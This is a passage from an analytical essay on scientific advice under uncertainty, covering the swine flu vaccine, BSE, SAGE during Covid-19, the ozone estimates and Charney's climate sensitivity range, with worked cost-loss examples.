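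The lack of a probability estimate and the tying of the vaccine's production to its use therefore did more damage than the science. Experts who thought a pandemic unlikely but possible were not proved wrong when none came. Buying the vaccine was not overcautious, even though the alarm was false. Injecting it into healthy adults that autumn probably was, though this is a closer call, because officials believed that the vaccine was almost harmless, which would have justified using it against even a remote threat. But the head of CDC's surveillance programme already expected some neurological complications, and nobody had worked out what to do if they were rare and the pandemic didn't come. Other countries were more restrained with the same evidence. Britain planned to vaccinate only people at high risk and kept a small stockpile, while Canada's advisers recommended vaccinating half the population.

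The participants' best defence is that they faced a deadline and, as far as they knew, an unnecessary vaccination programme would cause only sore arms and wasted money, while failing to vaccinate could lead to a catastrophe. Neustadt and Fineberg also reject the popular suspicion that Ford acted for electoral gain, since his advisers had told him that he could only lose politically. The surveillance system that CDC built for the programme was also good enough to detect a side effect that affected about one person in 100,000.

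### The Southwood report

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. The disease leaves tiny holes in the brain and is always fatal. Cattle caught it from feed that contained the processed remains of other animals, and in July 1988 the government banned feeding cattle and sheep remains to such animals. By then, four scientists led by Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, had begun to consider whether people were at risk. None of them was a leading specialist in this family of diseases.

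Southwood's group argued mainly by analogy with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep have had for more than two centuries. People had eaten sheep throughout that time, and nobody had found a link with Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), the human disease of this type. The group thought that cattle had probably caught scrapie from sheep remains in their feed, and expected BSE to be as harmless to people as scrapie. In February 1989 they reported that BSE was "most unlikely" to have implications for human health, but added that if they were wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

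The absence of human cases was almost no evidence either way. Diseases of this kind take years or decades to produce symptoms, so someone infected in 1986 would probably still have been well in 1989.

The group's precautions did not quite match its reasoning. In June 1988 it had advised the government to have sick cattle destroyed, which ministers ordered within weeks. It also wanted manufacturers to keep some cattle organs out of baby food. But infected cattle look healthy for years, so their brains could still end up in food for adults, and the group did not propose keeping them out. Southwood said in 1996 that the members had considered this but thought it a "no-goer", because the agriculture ministry already found their proposals radical. If so, they limited their recommendation to what they expected officials to accept. Readers of the report who didn't know this would naturally conclude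 that the brains were safe to eat.

### How the warning disappeared

The government soon went further than its advisers. In November 1989 it banned cattle brain, spinal cord and several other organs from human food in England and Wales. This was the most important measure for protecting people, but Phillips found that ministers and officials, anxious to prevent panic about beef, played down its importance to the public.

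Phillips also found that officials and ministers cited Southwood's conclusion for years as established scientific fact, though it was a provisional opinion. In May 1990 vets announced that a cat had died of a disease similar to BSE. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the death suggested that the analogy between BSE and scrapie might be wrong. The government's chief medical officer said that everyone could eat British beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. The chief medical officer's assurance depended on slaughterhouses removing the dangerous organs, but many people took it to mean that BSE itself could not hurt them.

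Some of those people worked in slaughterhouses and feed mills. Phillips concluded that nobody had made clear to the people carrying out the precautions, or to those enforcing them, that human lives might depend on their work. In 1995 government vets made unannounced visits and found that many slaughterhouses were handling the banned organs badly, and some had left pieces of spinal cord in carcasses. Until that December, food could still legally contain meat that machines had stripped from the backbone, and that meat could contain spinal cord.

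From April 1990 a standing committee, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, advised the government. Its members included people who had worked on these diseases. That year it agreed that beef was safe to eat, given the ban. Ministers came to rely on it heavily, sometimes for policy decisions as well as judgments of risk. Phillips thought the government could have made some of those decisions faster and better itself.

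In March 1996 the scientists who monitored CJD told the committee about ten people under 42 with a new form of the disease. The committee concluded that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban. The health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament of this conclusion on 20 March. A few months earlier he had said on television that there was no conceivable risk from the beef then on sale. More than 80 people were dead or thought to be dying of the new form when Phillips reported. The UK total has since reached 178, and about 50 people have died in other countries.

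### A small chance of a large harm

In both cases the experts seem to have thought there was a small chance of a very large harm. American officials treated the harm as almost certain, while British officials treated it as almost impossible. Neither committee had given officials a numerical estimate of the chance, which would have made these errors obvious.

An offal ban was cheap, because brains and spinal cords sold for little. Suppose it cost £40 million over several years (an invented figure). BSE cost the British government about £4 billion by 2002. Leaving out the deaths, the ratio of the ban's cost to the loss (C/L) is 1 per cent, or 2 per cent if the ban prevented only half the loss. The ban was worth having if the risk was higher than that, and "most unlikely" could easily mean 2 or 3 per cent. Southwood's group also had just one main argument, so the chance that it was flawed mattered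 a great deal. If there was one chance in ten that BSE would not behave like scrapie, and in that case one chance in four that people could catch it, the risk was 2.5 per cent. On the group's own wording, the ban was worth having, and the report should have recommended it.

The science was more at fault here than in 1976. Phillips thought that BSE probably did not come from scrapie at all, which removes much of the basis for the analogy. But relying on the analogy in 1989 was not foolish, and the committee's members clearly stated how bad an error would be. Ministers and officials were responsible for the larger failure, because they kept the reassuring half of the advice and stopped repeating the warning. Phillips thought that they believed what they said, and he rejected the charge that the agriculture ministry had deliberately favoured farmers over consumers.

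The report probably had a limited effect on the death toll. Epidemiologists later estimated that people had eaten about 450,000 infected cattle before the ban and another 280,000 or so between the ban and the end of 1995, when slaughterhouses were supposed to be removing the most infectious parts. A better report in February 1989 might have brought the ban forward by a few months, but people had already been exposed by then. The group also recommended monitoring CJD, which led to the creation of the unit that found the new disease, so, as with swine flu, surveillance set up alongside the advice revealed the mistake.

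### What became of the inquiries' advice

The US government's auditors' main recommendation about swine flu was that officials who must decide on very little evidence should set points in advance at which to reconsider. Neustadt and Fineberg take this up in their closing chapter, *Reflections*. Setting such points would have answered Alexander's question. Califano chose a different remedy. In February 1977, before deciding whether to release some of the stored vaccine for people at high risk from another strain, he called in a broader group of advisers and opened their meeting to the press and the public. He could then tell reporters that they had heard everything he had.

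Phillips wanted committees to explain their reasoning, admit uncertainty and publish their advice. During Britain's foot-and-mouth outbreak in 2001, Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a member of his inquiry, complained that the officials in charge had overlooked its recommendations. He feared that its 3,200-page report would become a "£26m doorstop", according to the trade news site Just Food. At the end of that year the government issued a code of practice for its scientific committees that adopted much of what Phillips wanted, including openness about uncertainty, but did not require them to state probabilities.

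## Public inquiries: the scientific advisers of the Covid-19 pandemic

Phillips had wanted scientific committees to publish their advice. Twenty years later, as Covid-19 spread through Britain, ministers told the public they were "following the science" while releasing little of it. Hallett (2025) found in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that the phrase or a variant was used at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The science came from SAGE, whose minutes the government did not publish until 29 May.

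Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, which the government set up in June 2022. Her evidence includes minutes, emails, witness statements and the notes that Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in the evenings. Few committees have left such a full record. Two of her reports concern the advisers. The July 2024 report covers the years of planning before the pandemic, and the November 2025 report covers governments' decisions during it.

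### How SAGE worked

SAGE has no permanent members. Vallance called its first meeting on the new virus for 22 January 2020 and chaired all 105 meetings up to February 2022, with England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, as co-chair. More than 350 scientists contributed, mostly unpaid. Sub-groups did much of the detailed work. SPI-M-O compared results from several teams of epidemic modellers, and SPI-B was made up of psychologists and other specialists in behaviour. NERVTAG, a committee that advises the health department on new respiratory viruses, did work for SAGE at its request but was not part of it.

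Vallance and Whitty drew up the first invitation list with SAGE's secretariat. Vallance later acknowledged a tendency to pick experts who were already "known". The psychologist James Rubin told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he was invited to the first Covid meeting partly because he already sat on NERVTAG (hearing transcript, *18 October 2023*, 2023). Leon Danon, a modeller at Bristol, thought SPI-M-O's advice was less robust than it could have been because modellers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group.

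Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SPI-B, replied that nobody had time for a wider search, and that only people who could get away from their jobs could contribute much. Whitty also warned that members of a very large committee have less room to argue. Both points are fair, but they are reasons to search before an emergency, as Hallett recommends. She wants a register of willing experts, updated through open applications.

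After each meeting the secretariat wrote minutes in the form of a consensus statement. The practice goes back to Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which recommended giving ministers "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". SAGE took no votes, unlike the American vaccine committees, which vote in public. Graham Medley, a co-chair of SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching a consensus delayed the advice by two days at most.

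Vallance and Whitty then briefed the prime minister, often walking straight from SAGE into a meeting of ministers. They were careful not to tell the scientists what the government had discussed. This protected the scientists from political pressure but left them unsure whether anyone had used their work, which Rubin said often seemed to vanish into "a black hole".

### Planning for influenza

Hallett concluded in her first report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Module 1* (2024), that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's plan was from 2011 and was for influenza. Officials assumed they could adapt it to other diseases, and it dealt more with coping with a virus than with stopping one. The government estimated in its 2017 public risk register that an influenza pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people and a new infectious disease up to 100.

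Hallett blamed this partly on groupthink. Advisers lacked the freedom to express differing views, outsiders did not challenge them, and ministers did not ask for other opinions. Planning around influenza was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, since influenza had caused every respiratory pandemic in the previous century. However, two dangerous coronaviruses had appeared since 2002, and South Korea had responded by building a system for testing and contact tracing.

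British officials had also considered the possibility. In 2016 they rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, one of those two coronaviruses, and the exercise raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing that the government never properly answered. Groupthink is therefore an incomplete explanation. Some people did voice the objection, and part of the failure was that the government did not act on it.

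### January to March 2020

SAGE did not underrate the danger at the start. On 28 January its members noted early signs that people without symptoms were passing on the virus. The next day ministers adopted a reasonable worst-case scenario of more than 800,000 deaths, later revised to more than 500,000. Both figures were for an epidemic that nobody tried to slow, so the lower actual toll doesn't show that they were wrong.

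By 25 February SAGE had also identified the main measures available. Drawing on experience in Asia, its members thought a combination of them had a realistic chance of reducing R, the average number of people each infected person infects, to about 1, the level above which an epidemic grows. They told policymakers that further work was unlikely to change this conclusion soon. In its closing submission to the inquiry, the Government Office for Science, which runs SAGE's secretariat, therefore argued that if Britain lost time in February, the scientific advice was not the reason.

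That defends the list of measures well, but it is a weaker defence of the advice on when to use them. The government planned to introduce the measures as the epidemic approached its peak, so it needed to know how fast infections were growing. On 16 March SAGE thought cases might be doubling every five to six days. A week later it estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days, and most later studies of the early epidemic found a doubling time of about three days.

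For example, if Covid patients fill a sixteenth of a country's intensive-care beds, they will fill all of them after four more doublings. That takes 22 days if their number doubles every five and a half days, but only 12 if it doubles every three. On 12 March Vallance told reporters that Britain was perhaps four weeks behind Italy, when the true gap was closer to two.

SAGE had poor data because Britain was testing few people and many infections had arrived unnoticed with travellers returning from the February school holidays. "We were, to a significant extent, flying blind," Vallance wrote. He also accepted that SAGE had tried to be too precise about the best moment to act. When growth is this fast and this uncertain, acting a week too early adds a week of restrictions, but acting a week too late can mean several times as many infections.

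Whitty gave another reason for waiting. On 9 March he said that if the government acted too early, people would tire of the restrictions and struggle to keep to them. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence, and members of SPI-B later said that the idea of "behavioural fatigue" had not come from them. Hallett cites the idea as advice for which nobody was clearly accountable, since the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had their own behavioural teams. People then kept to the first lockdown well. The Government Office for Science still considers the doubts about compliance legitimate, and they were at the time, but they were a guess and a poor basis for delay when infections were doubling twice a week.

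The modellers were also slow to examine a lockdown in detail, although China had imposed one in January. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said it was not clear to him that "such radical measures were politically acceptable", so the group spent less time on them in early March than it should have. Southwood's group had made the same kind of allowance when it left cattle brains out of its recommendations. Hallett puts much of the blame on the government, which had not told the scientists what it was trying to achieve or what it had ruled out. But the scientists could still have modelled a lockdown and left ministers to reject it.

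The advice changed in the days before 16 March. Hospitals and family doctors were reporting more cases than expected, and the modellers finally obtained health service data showing that patients would overwhelm intensive care. Researchers at Imperial College estimated that about 250,000 people would die in Great Britain even with the measures then planned.

According to a BBC News report on Hallett's findings, Whitty had been reluctant for Britain to be the first country to give up on containing the virus, although containment had failed by 12 March. On 16 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact. Modelling suggested that contacts outside the home had to fall by 75 per cent to bring R below 1, but surveys that week showed a fall of about 40 per cent. On 23 March Johnson ordered people to stay at home.

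The Government Office for Science describes these events as the acceleration of an existing plan, and Johnson and two senior officials told the inquiry the same. That description fits the measures, most of which SAGE had already listed, but not the aim, which changed from flattening a single peak to driving infections down and keeping them down.

### What a week was worth

Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, she estimates that this would have prevented approximately 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, and rejects the criticism that the lockdown was wrong. The figure comes from a model by Knock and colleagues at Imperial College, who estimated that the earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths in the first wave from 48,600 to 25,600. Their uncertainty range for the lower figure was 15,900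 to 38,400, so the number of deaths prevented could have been anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000.

Britain's statistics regulator objected to how the inquiry had presented this estimate. The inquiry wrote in its executive summary that modelling had "established" that deaths "would have been reduced". Humpherson (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, replied that this wording overstated the certainty and could mislead the public. He had also asked Neil Ferguson, the Imperial epidemiologist who gave the inquiry the estimate, what the model represented. In the model, both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March started a week earlier, whereas readers of the summary would think that only the lockdown did.

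The inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, conceded that "established" was too definitive, but said that Hallett's conclusion rested on all of her evidence, not on one model. He pointed out that the main report says "estimated" and "could have". Even so, the inquiry had left the uncertainty out of the short text that most people read, the same fault it had criticised in the advisers' minutes.

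Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdowns, accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They are right about the inquiry's wording. Some critics go further and doubt that the lockdown was necessary. The statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that infections had probably started to fall before 23 March.

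Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O and later succeeded Vallance, told the inquiry that hospital admissions peaked on 2 April, ten days after the lockdown, which is about how long infected people took to reach hospital. She argued that the peak would have come a week sooner if the voluntary measures had been enough. Both calculations rely on average delays that are uncertain by several days, and the two dates in dispute are only a week apart, so neither can establish whether the voluntary measures were enough.

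If the voluntary measures stopped the growth, starting them on 9 March would have saved lives, and if only the lockdown did, an earlier lockdown would have. Halving the deaths is a modest estimate for an epidemic that was doubling about every three days. The figure of 23,000 is therefore a more reliable estimate of what the whole set of measures would have achieved a week earlier than of the effect of legal compulsion. It also covers only the first wave. Some of the people spared by earlier measures would have caught the virus in the autumn, though by then doctors had better treatments.

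### The short lockdown that ministers declined

The advisers were less hesitant later in 2020. On 23 June Vallance and Whitty warned ministers that their plan for reopening was "treading the line between high risk and being foolhardy". The government did not consult them before announcing Eat Out to Help Out, a subsidy for restaurant meals in August. By September infections were rising quickly, and on the 21st SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of five measures to consider introducing immediately, including a "circuit breaker", a lockdown of about two weeks. The government adopted only the advice to work from home.

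On the same day, Vallance and Whitty told the public that if cases kept doubling every week, there would be about 50,000 a day by mid-October and more than 200 deaths a day a month later. Newspapers and some politicians accused them of scaremongering. By mid-October there were fewer than 20,000 confirmed cases a day, but random testing suggested about 35,000 new infections a day in England alone. Deaths passed 200 a day before the end of October, sooner than Vallance and Whitty had warned.

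Johnson had asked for other opinions, and the day before he heard from several scientists who disagreed with SAGE, including Heneghan, and from Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. Inviting critics is a good way to avoid groupthink. Tegnell has since written that there was strong consensus that a government needs to be active in a pandemic, which does not support the case for waiting.

In October ministers introduced three tiers of local restrictions without consulting SAGE. Vallance, who learned of the plan shortly before it took effect, wrote to the head of the civil service that "we are likely to see increasing numbers of cases". Cases rose, and England entered a second lockdown on 5 November.

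Some of this was a failure of understanding. In July Vallance had written in his notes that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". But the Treasury's observers at SAGE had understood its warnings, and ministers were entitled to decide that a lockdown would do more harm than good. They had a detailed estimate of the disease, however, and no estimate of the harm a lockdown would do. A paper prepared for the chancellor in September called a circuit breaker "catastrophic" and did not examine what would happen to the economy without one. The Treasury's chief economic adviser told the inquiry that nobody could reliably model the overall cost of a lockdown, which may be true.

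Hallett thinks that a short lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened the November one or possibly avoided it. Shortening it is more plausible. If infections are doubling every two weeks and a two-week lockdown halves them instead, they end at a quarter of the level they would have reached, which delays the epidemic by about four weeks. Wales tried a short lockdown from 23 October, and cases there were rising again within weeks. A delay would have helped because vaccination began on 8 December, but nobody could count on that in September. SAGE was right that weaker restrictions would not stop the growth, whether or not a short lockdown was the best response.

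### Omicron, and scenarios taken for forecasts

Epidemic modellers produce two kinds of result that look alike on a graph. A *forecast* is an estimate of what will happen, such as the number of cases next week. A *scenario* is an estimate of what would happen if certain assumptions held, for example if schools reopened or if a new variant were twice as infectious. A reasonable worst-case scenario assumes, among other things, that nobody takes countermeasures.

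Ministers often treated scenarios as predictions. They justified the November 2020 lockdown partly with draft reasonable worst-case scenarios, one of which showed 4,000 deaths a day by December. Deaths that winter peaked at about 1,300 a day, after the lockdown and the arrival of the more infectious Alpha variant, and the modellers took the blame for a failed prediction. The epidemiologist John Edmunds told the inquiry that people may at times have deliberately misunderstood the difference between a scenario and a prediction.

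Scientists also sometimes blurred the distinction between public forecasts and official scenarios. In July 2021 Ferguson said in an interview that 100,000 cases a day were almost inevitable once England lifted its restrictions. This forecast was wrong, as cases were already near a peak of about half that number.

The strongest charge of excessive alarm concerns Omicron, a variant that scientists in southern Africa reported in late November 2021. England responded on 8 December with more mask-wearing, working from home and compulsory passes for large events. Ten days later SPI-M-O published scenarios in which, without further restrictions, hospital admissions in England peaked at between 3,000 and 10,000 a day and deaths at between 600 and 6,000 a day. England added no further restrictions, and admissions peaked at a little over 2,000 a day and deaths at under 300.

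The alarm was partly justified, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry puts British deaths with Covid-19 from November 2021 to June 2022 at over 30,000. But both peaks were below the bottom of the scenarios' range, in conditions close to those the scenarios described.

In its reply, the Government Office for Science warned the inquiry against hindsight. It argued that nobody yet knew whether existing immunity would hold against Omicron, and that it would have been exceptionally dangerous to assume so. It attributed the mild outcome largely to vaccination. It also said that SAGE had offered several options short of a lockdown, and that the outcome does not invalidate the models because they "were not predictions or forecasts".

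The point about hindsight has some merit. South African doctors were already reporting milder illness, but South Africans are younger on average than the British, and many had recently been infected. British studies published on 22 and 23 December, a few days after the scenarios, showed that Omicron was considerably less likely than the previous variant to put people in hospital.

The last defence is weaker, because if modellers can always say that a scenario was not a prediction, it can never be wrong, and that is no use to a minister. Scenarios can at least be judged on whether their assumptions were reasonable and whether their range covered the likely outcomes. Here the range was at fault, because the modellers mostly assumed that Omicron was about as severe as the previous variant. When the editor of *The Spectator* asked Medley why they had not included a milder case, he replied that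 decision-makers were generally interested only in situations where they had to decide something. That policy might suit a specialist who knows about it, but anyone else would take 600 deaths a day to be the best that England could hope for.

The modellers did not say how likely their scenarios were. Suppose that further restrictions would have cost £10 billion and would have prevented £40 billion of harm if Omicron was severe and almost none if it was mild (both figures are invented). By the cost-loss rule, the restrictions were worthwhile only if the chance of a severe Omicron was above 25 per cent. Ministers had no probability in the scenarios to compare with that threshold. The probability would have been hard to estimate, but the modellers could at least have said whether Omicron was more likely than not to be severe, and they could have revised that answer on 23 December.

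Most of these models also assumed that people would change their behaviour only when the government changed the rules. But many people cancelled plans before Christmas in 2021, perhaps partly because of the warnings. Ferguson told the inquiry that few modellers try to predict such changes because nobody understands them well enough. Scenarios that leave them out tend to be too high when people are frightened, and modellers could say so in advance.

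### Confidence and dissent

Hallett judged SAGE favourably overall, finding that it gave high-quality advice at great speed and needed no fundamental change. She also found that the government limited the advice's usefulness by not stating its objectives. She was more critical of the minutes. They left out minority opinions, and SAGE's members only sometimes rated how confident they were in a statement. Whitty agreed that members should have graded their confidence from the beginning.

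Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who belonged to SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that a single agreed view gives policymakers too few options, and that leaving out the minority "might have given an impression of groupthink". He never attended SAGE, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's transcript *16 October 2023* (2023), so his evidence about its discussions is second-hand. The Government Office for Science replied that members argued vigorously, with "tell me why I am wrong" as the modellers' motto, and most participants who gave evidence described the discussions the same way. The two accounts are compatible, because a group can argue freely and then send out a text that leaves out the disagreement.

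Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, made the best case for consensus. He thought a prime minister given a range of opinions would ask which scientist to believe, and would end up following one person instead of a group whose members had tested their views against each other's. Hallett largely accepted this. She recommended keeping the consensus while stating the level of confidence, explaining the main uncertainties and offering ministers a set of options. She thought recording every difference of opinion would take too long in a crisis.

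Clearer minutes would not have changed every decision. On 17 September 2020 SAGE recorded with "high confidence" that cases, admissions and deaths would keep rising, and the government still declined a short lockdown. Confidence ratings would have helped more in March 2020, when a low rating on the estimated doubling time could have warned ministers that they might have much less time than they thought.

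Most of the secrecy has ended. Vallance pushed for publication in 2020 and later said that the minutes should have come out from the beginning. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, partly in protest at the lack of openness. Hallett thinks that the phrase "following the science" may have encouraged the abuse of scientists by implying that they had made the decisions. Three-quarters of the advisers who answered a press survey in late 2021 said they had received significant abuse.

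In March 2026 the UK Government (2026) replied to Hallett's recommendations. It promised to broaden its existing register of experts but described open applications as a longer-term ambition to explore. In a future emergency it will publish SAGE's minutes "as and when appropriate", a weaker commitment than the routine publication "at the earliest opportunity" that she asked for.

### Sweden and the World Health Organization

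Sweden relied mainly on voluntary measures, though it banned large gatherings and closed upper secondary schools for a time. A government-appointed commission reported in February 2022 that relying on advice and people's willingness to follow it had been fundamentally right, but that the measures had been too few and too late. Its members thought the government should have taken stronger steps in February and March 2020, such as briefly closing restaurants and shopping centres. They also criticised ministers for depending too much on a single expert body, the Public Health Agency, instead of seeking other opinions.

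The British and Swedish inquiries agree that their governments acted too late in the first wave, but disagree about whether restrictions should have been compulsory. There is some evidence for both views. In the spring of 2020 Sweden's death rate was about ten times Norway's, and Tegnell told the British inquiry that his country's response had not been totally successful. Over the first three years, however, Sweden had fewer excess deaths per person than Britain and most of Europe. Wood estimated that infections in Sweden, which had no lockdown, began to fall only a day or two after those in Britain.

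Comparisons with Sweden call for caution because Swedes more often live alone, and because people elsewhere might not have done voluntarily what Swedes did. The Government Office for Science warns against the comparison because Sweden is much less densely populated, but this is a weaker reason, since most Swedes live in towns and the empty forests don't affect how often they meet.

The World Health Organization (WHO) made a clearer mistake, in the opposite direction from the one SAGE's critics allege. On 28 March 2020 it posted on social media, "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." Its experts believed that the virus travelled mainly on surfaces and in droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two. In July, 239 scientists urged health authorities to recognise that people could also catch it from tiny particles that float in indoor air. The WHO then accepted that this might happen, but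 did not clearly describe the virus as airborne until late 2021. The WHO's false reassurance encouraged people to disinfect surfaces when they should have been opening windows.

SAGE also thought at first that airborne particles played a limited part. In April 2020 it set up a sub-group on how the virus spread, chaired by Catherine Noakes, an environmental engineer who studies ventilation. On 18 June it endorsed the group's finding that both droplets and airborne particles posed a risk. SAGE had recommended cloth masks in some enclosed spaces on 21 April, more than six weeks before the WHO advised healthy people to wear them. The WHO had relied heavily on specialists in hospital infection, who were used to thinking about hands and surfaces. Its chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said as she left in 2022 that it should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

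## Predictions checked by measurement: ozone, climate and reactor accidents

The modellers who advised SAGE could tell critics that their scenarios were not predictions. Some earlier groups are less able to make that defence. In the 1970s and 1980s, panels of the US National Academies made numerical estimates of ozone loss and climate warming, and a large team working for the American nuclear regulator estimated the chance of a reactor meltdown. These estimates can now be compared with several decades of measurements.

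### Ozone: four estimates in eight years

Ozone is a form of oxygen that absorbs ultraviolet light and is found mostly in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 35 kilometres up. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up there and break apart, releasing chlorine. The reaction that destroys ozone does not use up the chlorine, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical magazine article, gives their forecast as an ozone loss of 7 to 13 per cent over the next 100 years.

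Academies panels then made four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept releasing CFCs at about the same rate.

| Report | Eventual loss | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | Chemists found that a compound called chlorine nitrate stores some chlorine harmlessly |
| 1979 | 16.5% | A key reaction proved much faster than thought, which meant more hydroxyl in the air |
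| 1982 | 5 to 9% | Reactions that remove hydroxyl also proved faster than thought |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% | Further corrections of the same kind |

Most of the stratosphere's chlorine is held in hydrochloric acid. Hydroxyl, a fragment of the water molecule, frees the chlorine to destroy ozone, so more hydroxyl means less ozone.

Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that the second estimate of ozone loss was double the first, and that the 1979 panel expected half of the loss within 30 years. The estimated loss had fallen by more than half by the time the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) appeared. By 1984 modellers were also including methane and carbon dioxide, which offset some of the predicted loss and meant that total ozone might even increase.

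The estimates were unstable because each was a small difference between two larger numbers. In the models of the early 1980s, CFCs removed about half of the ozone at 40 kilometres but slightly increased it lower down, where there is far more of it. For example, a model with a loss of 9 units high up and a gain of 5 below predicts a net loss of 4. If a new laboratory measurement cuts the gain to 3, the predicted net loss rises to 6.

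The panels published ranges for their estimates of ozone loss, but the ranges were too narrow. The 1979 panel gave a range of 5 to 28 per cent, and within five years the Academies' own estimate had fallen below 5 per cent. The narrower ranges of 1982 and 1984 mostly reflected how closely the models agreed with one another, so they gave little indication of an error that all the models shared. A British government report of the time considered such estimates of doubtful significance, and it was right to doubt their precision.

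### The hole that no model contained

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station at Halley Bay had been thinning every spring since the 1970s. By October 1984 more than a third of it was gone. A NASA satellite had recorded the same loss, but its software flagged readings that low as probable errors.

The panels had modelled reactions among gases, and many of their models averaged the whole globe into one column of air, so they could not represent conditions specific to the Antarctic. In the polar winter, the stratosphere cools below about −78°C, which is cold enough for thin clouds to form. On the surface of the cloud particles, the compounds that store chlorine react with each other and give off chlorine gas. When the sun returns in September, it splits the gas into atoms, which within weeks destroy most of the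 ozone between about 14 and 20 kilometres. Chemists had considered reactions on particles, but they had few measurements and generally assumed the reactions were too slow to matter. In 1987 scientists flew instruments into the ozone hole and confirmed that chlorine was responsible.

The panels were right that CFCs destroy ozone but wrong about where the worst damage would occur. Their estimates of the worldwide loss are harder to judge, because they assumed that emissions would continue, and governments agreed to cut them in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. Still, the low estimates look too low. The encyclopedia article *Ozone depletion* puts the worldwide loss since the late 1970s at about 4 per cent, so the loss reached the top of the 1984 panel's long-run range without a century of emissions. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1991)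 found losses over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres, in spring and summer as well as in winter. The 1979 estimate may well have been closer to the truth than the better-informed ones that replaced it, but partly by luck, since its chemistry was wrong too.

The cost-loss rule would have favoured giving up CFC sprays at any of the four estimates of ozone loss. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the 1982 report estimated that every 1 per cent of ozone lost would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Even a 2 per cent loss would then mean 24,000 to 60,000 extra cases a year. The precaution was cheap, at least for spray cans, because manufacturers had other propellants. NASA researchers calculated in 2009 that if CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

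Even so, the response to the panels' findings was uneven. *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977) lists two documents released on the same day, one from the chemistry panel and one from its parent committee. The parent committee thought that some restriction was almost certainly necessary but advised waiting up to two years for better data. The next day the *New York Times* reported that scientists backed curbs on aerosols, while the *Washington Post* reported that they opposed a ban. The United States banned CFC propellants in 1978 but dropped plans for wider limits in the early 1980s, and the falling estimates of ozone loss probably made that easier. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had published the results that established the cause of the ozone hole, so the negotiators were acting on roughly what the panels had told them since 1976.

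### Charney's range

Jule Charney's panel, which gave the second opinion on JASON's carbon dioxide study, took on a narrower problem. Its nine scientists met in the summer of 1979 to estimate how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled and the climate had time to settle. They had results from two modelling groups. One model gave about 2°C and another nearly 4°C. The panel allowed half a degree for error at each end and estimated 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C as the most probable value.

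*Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) quotes minutes in which the Academies' own Climate Research Board complained of the panel's "hurried and irregular procedures". Yet the panel's estimate has held up well. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave the same best estimate, 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as the panel's range 42 years earlier.

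Nobody can directly measure how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world, because the oceans take centuries to warm through. The warming so far, about 1.4°C, provides a rough check. Each addition of carbon dioxide has a little less effect than the one before, so the 50 per cent rise so far has had about 60 per cent of the effect of a doubling. If carbon dioxide were the only influence, a doubling would bring 1.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.3°C, and more later as the oceans catch up. But other gases have added to the warming, and haze from burning fuel has offset some of it, so the IPCC also drew on evidence from ice ages and the physics of clouds.

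Charney's panel succeeded partly because its range was so wide that the true value was likely to fall within it. The panel also searched for an overlooked physical effect that might make the warming negligible and reported finding none, a kind of search the ozone panels could have done more of. It added that the oceans might delay the warming by several decades, and they have delayed it. It declined to judge the social consequences, which it considered outside its expertise.

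### Nierenberg's report

In 1980 Congress passed a law to subsidise synthetic fuels, many of them made from coal. The law also required the Academies to study what the carbon dioxide would do to the climate and to society. William Nierenberg, a physicist who ran the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and had co-written JASON's study, chaired the committee. Its report, *Changing Climate*, came out in October 1983. It ran to nearly 500 pages, with separate chapters by physical scientists and economists and a ninety-page synthesis in the name of the whole committee.

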